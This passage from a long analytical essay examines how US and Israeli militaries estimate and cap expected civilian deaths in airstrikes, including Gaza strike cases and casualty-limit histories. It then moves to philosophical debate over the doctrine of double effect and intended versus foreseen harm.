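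Some parts of the method err on the side of caution. It rounds up the radii and the final totals, and an analyst may base a calculation on the weakest nearby building instead of the nearest one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result a conservative picture of the risk, but they forbid analysts to present it as a precise "casualty count". Estimates go out of date quickly, and analysts must warn the commander if they have no images less than 90 days old. When time is short, aircrew or soldiers on the ground may make a quicker estimate, usually by voice, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode".

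The 2015 text also notes that most incidents of harm to civilians come from misidentifying the target. An estimate of bystanders does not help with this, because it leaves out the target, who is assumed to be a fighter.

### Comparing estimates with what happened

A method like this can be checked by comparing its estimates for a few hundred strikes with the number of people actually killed or injured. The US military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study called for such a check in 2010. Larry Lewis, a co-author of that study who later worked at the research organisation CNA, repeated the call with a colleague in 2018, in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*. They wrote that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data", according to Defense Daily, and suggested using the results to correct it, possibly with AI. They noted that this could also help commanders, since the method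 might be overestimating casualties in some situations and leading them to rule out strikes unnecessarily.

Around the start of 2021, Lewis told Defense Daily that very little had been done because the work had no dedicated funding and nobody responsible for it. He saw a systematic problem with strikes on buildings, which kept causing civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

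Without a systematic comparison, most of the evidence comes from individual strikes. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The American general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside. Bad weather had kept drones and aircraft from filming the building for two days, and planners skipped even an informal estimate of civilian deaths because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known about the civilians.

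A formal estimate might not have prevented these deaths. The method does not account for secondary explosions, and a table of typical population densities would hardly have predicted more than 100 people sheltering in one building. But John Emery, who has written on the ethics of casualty estimation software, told Defense Daily that the US military had assumed away a high probability of civilian deaths that its own earlier assessments had indicated.

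The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) found similar failures on a larger scale. It drew on internal military assessments and reporters' visits to more than 100 places where civilians had been killed or injured. According to a summary on the news site SpaceWar, US forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria over five years, with far less precision than officials had claimed. A military spokesman told the newspaper that minimising harm to civilians was "a strategic necessity as well as a legal and moral imperative".

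Investigations of failed strikes show what can go wrong but not how often, because strikes that harm nobody attract little attention. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, written by people who had served in military operations, acknowledges that perspective bias can affect both sides of the debate. Official casualty figures, by contrast, can miss deaths. A CNA brief explains that fighter aircraft cannot detect civilian casualties as some drones can, and recommends that militaries use drones to watch the site after a strike and take reports from outside groups more seriously. If a military fails to predict deaths and then fails to detect them, its estimates will look accurate when they are not.

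### The Israeli phone model

In Gaza, Israeli officers sometimes made much more careful estimates than the American tables allow. In the most rigorous cases, according to Kingsley, they hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him and could tell how many floors he had climbed. They sometimes also tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, the military was pursuing too many people to do this for most low-ranking fighters.

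Seventeen soldiers and officials described what officers routinely did instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each from the signals that mobile phone towers received, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to work out what share of the residents remained. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as they had left the neighbourhood. In symbols:

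people expected inside = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

The American and Israeli methods both apply an average to a particular house. The American table gives an average for a type of building in a region, while the Israeli model gave one for a neighbourhood on a given day. The Israeli model was therefore better suited to a war in which most people were moving, and it might have worked reasonably well if families had left at random and their phones had kept working.

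In Gaza, power cuts and network failures cut off the phones of people who were still there. A phone that seemed to be in one neighbourhood could be in the next. Three officers pointed out that people cluster together in wartime, so one house may be empty while the one next door holds four families. Eight officers said the estimates were often hours old by the time the bomb fell. The air force did not always recheck them.

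In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. According to an official familiar with the attack, intelligence officers had last checked where he was, and who was with him, seven hours before the strike. The strike killed two women, but the money changer had left and survived. When information is this old, both the expected civilian deaths and the anticipated military advantage can be wrong. In this case, the strike could no longer bring the advantage expected from killing him.

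A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 shows how badly the model could underestimate the number of people in a building. The military said it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel, and it hit a three-storey house. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers said dozens of relatives had since moved in, 52 people were inside, and at least 42 died. Kingsley doesn't report the officers' estimate, but the neighbourhood was largely empty by then, so the model would have suggested a handful of people. Even if nobody had left the area, the model would have predicted only 16. A manual check of the residents' phones might have found nobody, because the whole territory had lost phone reception several hours before.

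From November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model produced catastrophically imprecise estimates. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues in November and December to use drones more often to look for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks, according to internal assessments. The Israeli military did not answer the Times's questions about the model, but said that its methods in general, including its use of digital technologies, follow the rules of law.

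### A house with 24 residents

An invented example shows how much a single estimate can conceal. Suppose a house had 24 civilian residents before the war, and phone activity suggests that 60 per cent of the sector's people have left. The model then expects 24 × 0.4 = 9.6 people inside. If the planned bomb is likely to kill 80 per cent of the people in the house, the casualty factor is 0.8 and the estimate is 9.6 × 0.8, or about 7.7 deaths. (An American analyst could not use 0.8, and with a factor of 1.0 would get ten.)

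The officer sees 7.7, which looks like a measurement because it has a decimal place. The same neighbourhood figure is compatible with very different houses:

| What happened in this house | People inside | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone left | 0 | 0 |
| People left at the neighbourhood's rate | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Nobody left | 24 | 19.2 |
| Relatives moved in, and 30 people are sheltering | 30 | 24 |

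If the casualty limit were ten, the estimate of 7.7 would be under the limit, but the strike might kill 24 people. An officer who saw a range from 0 to 24 would realize that he knows very little about this house and should find out more before approving the strike. The American instruction requires analysts to tell commanders about assumptions and uncertainties, but its worksheet still ends in a single total for each time of day.

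The estimate for a house can be wrong even when the neighbourhood average is exactly right. Families usually leave together, so in a group of ten identical houses with 24 residents each, six might be empty and four full. Sixty per cent of the residents would have left, matching the estimate from phone data, and the model would predict 7.7 deaths for every house. But a strike on a full house would kill about 19 people, and a strike on an empty one would kill nobody.

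But the air force would strike these houses when the man it was looking for was at home, not at random, and a man is more likely to be at home if his family has stayed. If he always stays with them, every strike will hit a full house and kill about 19 people, two and a half times the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because a fighter might send his family south and stay behind alone.

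### Errors that repeat across every strike

Some mistakes largely cancel out over a campaign. If one family had gone to visit relatives and another had guests, the officer would overestimate the deaths from one strike and underestimate the deaths from the other, and the total would still be about right. This would not help the second family, but commanders would have a fair idea of how many civilians their campaign was killing.

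Other mistakes bias every estimate in the same direction. Suppose a power cut cuts off half the phones of the people who have stayed. The sector then seems to have 20 per cent of its residents left instead of 40 per cent, and the estimate for the invented house falls from 7.7 deaths to 3.8. Over 100 such strikes, officers would expect about 380 deaths when the true figure was nearer 770, even if they made no errors in the calculation. If the people who stayed used their phones more than before the war, the model would overestimate deaths instead. A table that understated the number of people in apartment blocks at night would lower the night-time estimate for every apartment block until someone corrected the table.

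Automating the calculation changes the risk mainly because hundreds of officers using the same model share its mistakes. An officer who guesses badly without a model affects only his own strikes, and a colleague may guess differently. Agreement between estimates from the same model is no evidence that they are correct.

Counting the dead after a sample of strikes would reveal a large error common to the estimates fairly quickly. If officers had predicted four deaths at each of 30 houses and investigators found an average of eight, the next estimates could be doubled. Eleven officers who helped choose targets told Kingsley's team that the Israeli military rarely tried to make such counts, even when it reviewed a strike, so they could hardly tell how accurate the model was. Records kept by others would not always have supplied the missing counts. Hazem Malaka, one of the brothers who survived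 the strike on 16 November, said that most of his dead relatives were never officially recorded because their bodies were still under the rubble and had not reached the hospital where deaths are registered.

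## How many civilian deaths each strike may risk

With a casualty limit of ten, the officer in the example can approve a strike that he expects to kill five civilians. If he expected 15, he would have to send the request to a higher commander, who could refuse it, ask for a smaller bomb or approve it unchanged. Formally, the limit determines only who makes the decision, but people in both the American and Israeli militaries have also used it for other purposes.

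### Trigger, ceiling or permission

An officer with a limit of ten could understand it in several ways:

| How the officer reads the limit | Five expected deaths | Fifteen expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for review | He weighs the deaths against the military advantage and may refuse | A higher commander does the weighing |
| Ceiling | He weighs them and may refuse | Nobody may approve the strike |
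| Permission | He treats the deaths as already approved | He asks for a higher number |

Only the last reading removes the weighing that the proportionality rule requires. There is a separate dispute over whether any number could properly replace that judgment.

In American documents, the limit is mostly a point above which a strike needs higher approval. The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff defines the cut-off value as a threshold above which a regional command must forward the target to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision. The number appears in the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may fight. According to the Joint Staff (2009), the president or the defence secretary sets these thresholds for each operation.

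The rest of the 2015 text is less consistent than its definition. The last of the procedure's five questions is whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go higher. The chapter on casualty estimates repeats only the second half. It restates the law of proportionality in the next paragraph, but it also says that the commander uses the estimate to determine "if effects can be applied to the target" and who may approve the strike. A busy staff could easily take an estimate under the limit to mean both that the harm is not excessive and that the decision need not go higher.

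American and Israeli limits are not quite comparable. The American estimate counts people injured as well as killed, while Israeli officers generally describe their limits as the number of civilians they could risk killing.

### American limits from 2001 to 2018

Peter Gersten, a retired US air force officer, told Defense Daily how the numerical limit on civilian deaths came about. He said commanders did not normally discuss one before 2001. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who ran the Predator operations cell, said the air commander wanted to fire, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

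A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. Gersten says the purpose was to overcome objections from lawyers and "other second guessers". If the limit had been six and four people were present, the commander could have gone ahead. On this account, the American number was first meant to permit strikes, whatever the later instructions said. Gersten was recalling this two decades later, and he had wanted the strike. He also thinks the number was a poor tool, because it does not account for the confusion and time pressure under which commanders decide.

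Retired officers and unnamed officials gave Defense Daily and Military Times, in *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), these figures for later campaigns:

| Campaign | Reported limit per strike |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, during the troop surge that began in 2007 | As high as 26 for some targets |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 |
| Iraq and Syria, early campaign against Islamic State | Zero for most targets |
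| Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10 in some areas |

The limit also depended on the target. Gersten, who became deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30, while for a low-level commander it was typically zero. A retired officer told Military Times that in September 2014 commanders had located seven buildings that Islamic State used as headquarters in the Syrian city of Raqqa, but left them standing because destroying them would have hurt civilians nearby.

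In late 2015 the Pentagon let the commander of the campaign, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, authorize riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's approval. In several areas he could accept up to ten civilian casualties. Such an area might be a single city block, and the permission might last a few hours. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval. Defense Daily dates the loosening of the rules to the end of 2016, so the limits probably rose in stages.

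Gersten said that when he needed a value above the limit, such as 14 or 15, he telephoned General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, sometimes in the middle of the night. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. This doesn't prove the review was a formality, because Gersten may have called only about strikes he expected Austin to accept, and nobody has counted any he dropped to avoid calling.

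The Pentagon removed the values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued that the zero limit was much stricter than the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch wanted to keep a number because it forced commanders to discuss civilian deaths before a campaign began. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better under lower limits. That is plausible, but hard to establish from death tolls, because armies tend to raise the limit and bomb more at the same time. In November 2015, as the American rules loosened, the coalition dropped 3,227 bombs, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

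### American rules in 2025 and 2026

No casualty limit is publicly known for the American strikes on Yemen in 2025 or on Iran in 2026, and there may not have been one. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports from interviews with more than a dozen current and former national security personnel that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Lowering the level of authorisation has much the same effect as raising a casualty limit, because more junior officers can approve strikes they once had to refer to their superiors.

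The administration also ended the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2025. The programme began in 2022 and called for planners to map civilians' locations in real time before an attack. Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

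In a briefing on 2 March 2026, Hegseth promised that "no stupid rules of engagement" would affect the Iran operation, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* reports that he boasted in the first days of the war that he had cut the rules to a minimum. These remarks show that he wanted looser rules, but not what the orders contained. By June the head of Central Command had sent his commanders a memo about their duty to protect civilians.

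The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A death toll does not show whether commanders accepted those deaths in advance. When strikes in Iran repeatedly hit places where families gather, Human Rights Watch's *Americans Deserve Answers About Civilian Casualties in Iran* (2026) listed bad intelligence, bad targeting decisions, and a higher level of accepted risk as possible causes. If the military had a limit and published its estimates, outsiders could begin to tell these causes apart.

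### Israel's order of 7 October 2023

The Israeli military sorts strikes into four levels of civilian risk, according to Kingsley:

| Level | Civilian deaths an officer may risk |
|---|---|
| Zero | None |
| One | Up to 5 |
| Two | Up to 10 |
| Three | Up to 20 |

In earlier wars with Hamas, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more, though the actual toll was sometimes much higher.

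The order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 made Level Three the standard. Mid-ranking officers could now risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. They needed a senior commander's approval only when the target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or clinic, and senior commanders regularly gave it. A senior officer told Kingsley's team that the leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was under threat and feared an invasion by Hamas's allies in Lebanon. Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel when the order went out.

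The order also made warnings optional. In August 2014 the air force attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad. Officers telephoned two neighbours, then dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, without warning, a jet bombed a house where he was visiting his siblings. According to his brother, the strike killed him and 20 members of his family, including a two-month-old baby. Kingsley does not report how many deaths the officers expected.

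Intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine recalled a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike on a junior fighter. The officer called B. said it was 15 in the first week, but staff hardly applied it because they could not tell whether people were at home. B. said it then fell to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was in. Later it rose again. Kingsley does not report a drop to five in October. The officers may have worked under different commands, or B. may be describing a temporary instruction.

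Both militaries accepted more civilian deaths for more important targets, but their rules differed most for low-ranking ones. By Gersten's figures, the American limit was typically zero for a low-level commander, while the Israeli limit was 15 or 20 even for a junior fighter, a less important target.

### Strikes above the limit

Israeli officers could ask to risk many more than 20 civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. One of +972 Magazine's sources, D., recalled a calculation of "how many for a brigade commander, how many for a battalion commander". Four officers told Kingsley's team that senior generals, or sometimes the political leadership, occasionally approved strikes they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

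Three of the four said that one of these strikes was aimed at Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Israeli aircraft bombed the crowded Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 and killed him. Airwars collected reports that the strike killed 126 to 143 civilians, including at least 68 children, and 12 to 24 fighters. The limit triggered a review, as it was meant to, and those at the top approved the request.

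B., one of +972 Magazine's sources, said his unit knew that a strike on a battalion commander in Gaza City on 2 December would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. The final toll of that strike may have been well below the authorised number. A paramedic who reached the scene counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, though residents kept digging for four more days.

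The military denies this. A spokesman, Peter Lerner (Peter Werner in The Washington Times), wrote in April 2024 that no Hamas member "was targeted with an expected 100 civilian casualties". The officers' accounts contradict him. The officers are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, but they gave specific dates and names, and officers were still giving such accounts when Kingsley's team published eight months later.

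### The limit of 500 a day

A limit on each strike does not limit the total number of civilians endangered. At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the high command issued an order setting a daily limit, under which strikes in Gaza could together endanger up to 500 civilians.

Military officials told Kingsley's team that the order was a precaution that capped the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar then at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. Kingsley's report does not show that any officer did so, and officers had little time to, because the high command removed the limit two days later.

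If the daily limit had stayed, it would have restricted the bombing severely. Twenty-five strikes at Level Three would have used up the day's allowance. In the first five weeks Israel hit about 430 targets a day, and at that pace the average strike could have endangered little more than one civilian. After 10 October, only each officer's own view of what the law allowed limited the number of strikes. Kingsley reports that on some later days Gaza's authorities announced more than 500 deaths, but he could not establish how many of the dead were civilians or whether they had all died that day.

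### Tighter rules from November 2023

On 5 November 2023 the leadership halved the standard limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. Officers now needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in such a strike. By late January 2024 they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer, so the rules remained far looser than before the war.

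Israel also slowed its bombing, from nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. The lower limit on civilian deaths may have contributed, but there were other reasons. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army stopped bombing junior fighters at home mainly to save bombs for a possible war in Lebanon.

### Did officers weigh each strike?

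A spokesman for Israel's military (IDF, 2024) said its officers must judge proportionality for "each specific strike, and not categorically". He said the military had not "automatically approved" attacking any Hamas member when 15 to 20 casualties were expected.

Several of +972 Magazine's sources say that officers approved strikes by category. According to them, officers allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for every suspected junior fighter, whatever his age or importance, without separately weighing what his death would achieve. A., who worked in a target operations room, said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". E., another intelligence officer, said there were regulations, but very lenient ones.

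The military is describing its procedures and the officers are describing their work, so both accounts could be partly accurate. An officer who compared an estimate of 12 with a limit of 20 and then signed may have recorded this as an individual assessment. The military acknowledged to Kingsley's team that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, while insisting that its methods were lawful. The public evidence can't establish how often an officer refused a strike that was under the limit because the target was not worth the deaths. Such refusals would be the best sign that officers were treating the number as a trigger. B. complained that under the limit of five his unit gave up strikes because too many people were at home, which shows that officers obeyed the limit as a ceiling, at least for a time.

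### What people set and what software did

In all these accounts, people chose the numbers, and no source describes software that chose or raised a limit. American presidents, defence secretaries and commanders set the cut-off values. Israel's military leadership set the limits of 20 and 500 and the later limit of ten, and senior generals or politicians approved the exceptions.

Software proposed the names, signalled when a man was home and supplied many of the estimates. It is less clear whether software or an officer compared the estimate with the limit. +972 Magazine's sources said the fixed limit saved time on each target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told The Washington Post, in a report the NZ Herald republished, that Israel's looser threshold, together with the faster pace and doubts about accuracy, led to more deaths. The military replied that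 the tools had reduced harm to civilians by making its work more accurate.

Better information can lower the expected deaths from a particular strike even as a higher limit and a longer list of targets raise the total. Once software supplied the targets, a change to the limit affected thousands of houses.

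## Whether the line between intended and foreseen harm matters

A casualty limit covers deaths that officers expect but say they do not aim at. It rests on the idea, known as double effect, that such deaths are easier to justify than deaths an attacker sets out to cause. Most moral philosophers once accepted this idea, but many now reject it. Jeff McMahan defends it in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), but thinks it has probably become a minority position in his field. Between 2000 and 2007, when he helped edit the journal *Ethics*, he reviewed several articles by younger philosophers who dismissed it in a footnote.

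### The two bombers

In McMahan's version of the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, the pilots differ only in their aims. Both fight for the same just cause and drop the same bombs on the same military facility, which stands next to a children's hospital. Either raid would destroy both buildings, kill the same children and win the war.

The tactical bomber wants only to destroy the facility. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy government will surrender out of fear, and he bombs the facility only because that is the best way to bring down the hospital.

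Defenders of double effect all condemn the terror bomber but differ in strictness. Traditional Catholic writers hold that nobody may ever intend to kill an innocent person. Many secular defenders make the weaker claim that killing people as a means needs a stronger justification than killing the same number as a side effect.

### Bennett: the victims need only seem dead

Jonathan Bennett, an early critic, tried to say exactly what the difference between the two pilots is. He proposed asking each of them whether he would have called off the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. Their answers depend on what else they imagine changing along with that belief:

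| What the pilot imagines changing | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Only his belief about the deaths | Flies, because he still expects morale to collapse | Flies, because he still expects to destroy the facility |
| That belief, and his beliefs about both the causes and the results of the deaths | Cancels, because without deaths there is no terror | Cancels, because a raid that killed nobody must have missed the facility |
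| That belief, and his beliefs about the results of the deaths only | Cancels | Flies |

Only the last version of the question separates the pilots. Bennett accepted that it captures a real difference in what they intend, but he could not see why such a fine difference should matter morally. Both pilots knowingly follow a course that leads to the children's deaths. Both would also welcome news of those deaths, the tactical bomber because it would show that his bombs had gone off in the right place.

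Bennett then argued that, strictly speaking, even the terror bomber does not intend the deaths:

1. A person intends as a means only what his plan strictly needs.
2. The terror bomber's plan needs the enemy government to believe that the children are dead until it surrenders.
3. The plan would work just as well if the children turned out afterwards to be alive.
4. So the terror bomber intends only that the children seem dead, and merely foresees that they will die.
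5. So a rule against intended killing does not condemn him.

Bennett himself found this result absurd, and concluded that the idea of an "intended means" is too unclear to matter morally. The result is hard to avoid by rejecting the opening premise, because that premise gives sensible answers in other cases. Suppose a politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows that the union will never recover, but he does not care what happens to it after December. He seems to have intended the union to collapse only for that month.

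The usual reply is that some effects are so close to what a person aims at that he must count as intending them too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reprints the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of explorers trapped in a cave by rising flood water. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and not to kill him. But she admitted that defenders of the doctrine would have trouble saying how close an effect must be to count as intended.

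Closeness also seems to rule out cases that defenders want to allow. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan 1994) describes a person whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower. Followers of Aquinas say that she may fire it, intending to stop the attacker and merely foreseeing that he will die. But burning a man to death is at least as close to stopping him as bombing children is to making them seem dead. If closeness rules out the terror bombing, it seems to rule out her self-defence as well.

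### Quinn: using people in a way that harms them

The American philosopher Warren Quinn accepted that the terror bomber may not strictly intend the deaths, and changed the doctrine so that this no longer mattered. He distinguished direct from indirect harmful agency. In direct agency, someone deliberately involves other people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they are harmed as a result. In indirect agency, he intends no such involvement, or what he intends for them does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber does intend his bombs to hit the children, so his agency is direct even if he needs them only to look dead. The tactical bomber has no use for the children, so his agency is indirect. Quinn held that direct agency needs a stronger justification, but he did not forbid it absolutely.

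Quinn's wording covers too much. In one of McMahan's examples, a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew involved him deliberately, and harm followed, but nobody would blame the nephew. Quinn could answer that direct agency matters only when the act would already violate a right, and asking someone to close a window violates no right. But then the doctrine gives no grounds for objecting to a second nephew, who sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him so that he can inherit.

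Fischer and his co-authors found a similar problem in a case where someone does violate a right. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date, so he lies to Sam about music at a coffeehouse to get him out of the library. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack's small lie would count as direct agency in Sam's death.

McMahan's repair looks at what the agent believes. On his version, there is a special objection to an act if the agent intends some effect on a person and one of the following is true:

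- the effect is itself a harm;
- the agent believes that it amounts to a harm under another description;
- the agent believes that it is enough to cause a serious harm, or to make one highly likely.

The objection applies to the terror bomber because he intends his bombs to hit the children and believes that this will kill them. It also applies to the nephew who hopes for lightning, but not to the one who only wants the windows closed.

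The affected person's duty, consent or guilt can cancel the objection. A court that summons a juror deliberately restricts her liberty, but she has a duty to serve. The woman with the flame-thrower may fire because her attacker is guilty. McMahan therefore gives up the traditional explanation, that she is innocent because she did not intend to kill. This seems a small concession for anyone who already thinks that a murderous attacker has lost some of his protection.

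It is harder to say why using people should be worse than disregarding them. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argues that direct agency involves an offensive presumption that the victim is "available for one's purposes". Bennett later replied, of the person who kills as a side effect, "He is treating them as nothing; they play no part in his plan" (quoted in an essay on E-International Relations). Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that people can perform some of the acts the doctrine is supposed to permit for exactly the reasons Quinn finds offensive, so his explanation would make those acts wrong too.

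Quinn identifies a wrong that only the terror bomber commits. But the tactical bomber's victims also have a serious complaint, and Quinn does not show that it is weaker than that of the terror bomber's victims.

### Kamm: acting because people will die

Frances Kamm, an American philosopher who rejects the traditional doctrine, argues that the choice between "intended" and "merely foreseen" leaves out a third possibility, in which a person acts because an effect will occur but not in order to bring it about. She calls this triple effect.

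In her example, a pilot can destroy a munitions factory, but the enemy would normally rebuild it at once, making the raid pointless. The pilot also knows that the explosion will kill children nearby, and that their parents will be too grief-stricken to rebuild. He bombs the factory because he expects this.

By Bennett's test the pilot looks like a terror bomber, since he would not have flown if he had believed the children would live. But he aims only at the factory and does nothing extra to make sure the children die. If they were away that day, he would cancel the raid, whereas a terror bomber might go looking for them. Kamm thinks that he does not intend their deaths and that his raid can be permissible.

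McMahan is not persuaded by this kind of reasoning. He discusses a similar case in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley towards one man because his body will stop it before it reaches five others. McMahan thinks that if she then finds she has time to free the man, she must do so, and that this makes it hard to believe she was entitled to send the trolley towards him.

The same question applies to Kamm's pilot. Suppose he finds, on the way to the factory, that he could warn the families without risk to himself. If he keeps quiet because he needs the parents' grief, he is relying on the deaths much as a terror bomber does. To stay within triple effect, he would have to be willing to give a warning that made his mission useless.

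### Thomson and Scanlon: judging the pilot or judging the raid

Two other American philosophers, Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, argue that the doctrine confuses two questions. One is whether a pilot may drop the bombs, and the other is what we should think of him for dropping them. Their arguments fit together like this:

1. Whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, which come from facts about the world.
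2. The two raids kill the same children, destroy the same facility and end the war in the same way.
3. A person can choose between acts, but cannot choose which considerations strike him as reasons.
4. So a pilot's aim cannot make an otherwise permissible raid impermissible.
5. The aim tells us only about his character and how well he reasoned.

Thomson imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility. She thinks it absurd to tell him to find out by "looking inward" for his intention. She also describes Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die and buys what he believes is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says Alfred may surely give it to her, whatever his intention.

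Kamm adds an argument from the victims' side. If the tactical bomber may drop the bombs, the people below have no further right that a pilot drop them only for a good reason. They are in the same position whether the tactical bomber or the terror bomber is flying.

McMahan replies that few people who think intentions matter have ever told anyone to decide what to do by examining their own intentions. A conscientious pilot usually works out what he may do before he forms an intention. The terror bomber already has a plan and can ask whether he may carry it out. McMahan answers that the bomber may not kill children to frighten their government.

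McMahan says that Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not in order to kill her. The case seems paradoxical partly because Alfred falsely believes the medicine is poison. A loving husband who reasonably believed the same thing would face a puzzle too. Most philosophers distinguish between what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence and given the agent's own beliefs, so "May he give it to her?" has more than one correct answer.

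McMahan challenges Scanlon's claim about choice with the case of a man who could easily save a stranger's life. Her need is the only reason he has to help, and it doesn't move him. If permissibility concerns only what people can choose, and he can't choose to be moved by her need, it seems he does nothing wrong by letting her die. McMahan thinks this is clearly false. People can think about which reasons are good and decide to act on them, and we blame those who don't bother.

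McMahan also accepts that a bad intention makes an act wrong for the person who has it but gives other people little reason to prevent it, which makes his view less strange. Suppose a commander has two pilots for a justified raid. One has the right intention but would probably miss, and the other would hit the target precisely but wants to terrorise the population. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly.

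FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson and others misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. He distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. We can ask whether an act of this type has a justification in which the deaths are only a side effect, without examining the intentions of the person who performs it. This avoids Thomson's objection to looking inward at the agent's intentions. But it may also mean that a raid the tactical bomber can justify stays permissible when the terror bomber flies it, which is close to Thomson's own view.

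Critics who set intention aside still need to explain why terror bombing is usually wrong. Bennett accepted that it might sometimes be morally all right. Thomson assumed that large-scale terror bombing is almost never necessary for any acceptable purpose in war, so her objection depends on the bombing not working. Scanlon argues that killing civilians in war can be permissible only when the act brings a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and that terror does not count as one.

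McMahan tests this with a third bomber. The enemy government holds regular referendums on the war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a certain level. The third bomber kills enough of the war's civilian supporters to bring support below that level. Their deaths cause the surrender directly, without frightening anyone into it.

McMahan argues that military advantage has no moral value in itself and matters only because it helps a just cause. If Scanlon allows civilians to die for the sake of something that merely leads to victory, he has no obvious reason to object to a bomber who kills civilians because their deaths will lead to victory directly, yet most people would condemn that bomber. Scanlon could say that civilian deaths may be a side effect of victory but never its cause. But suppose a tactical bomber destroys a facility and, to his surprise, the enemy is so horrified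 by the civilian deaths that it surrenders at once. The deaths have then caused the victory, and it is hard to believe that this makes his raid impermissible.

McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not include a rule about intentions, but he argues that the rule explains many firm beliefs better than the alternatives do. This is a good argument for someone who is sure that the third bomber acts wrongly, but a weak one for someone who, like Bennett, is willing to give up that belief.

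### McIntyre and Anscombe: many excuses under one name

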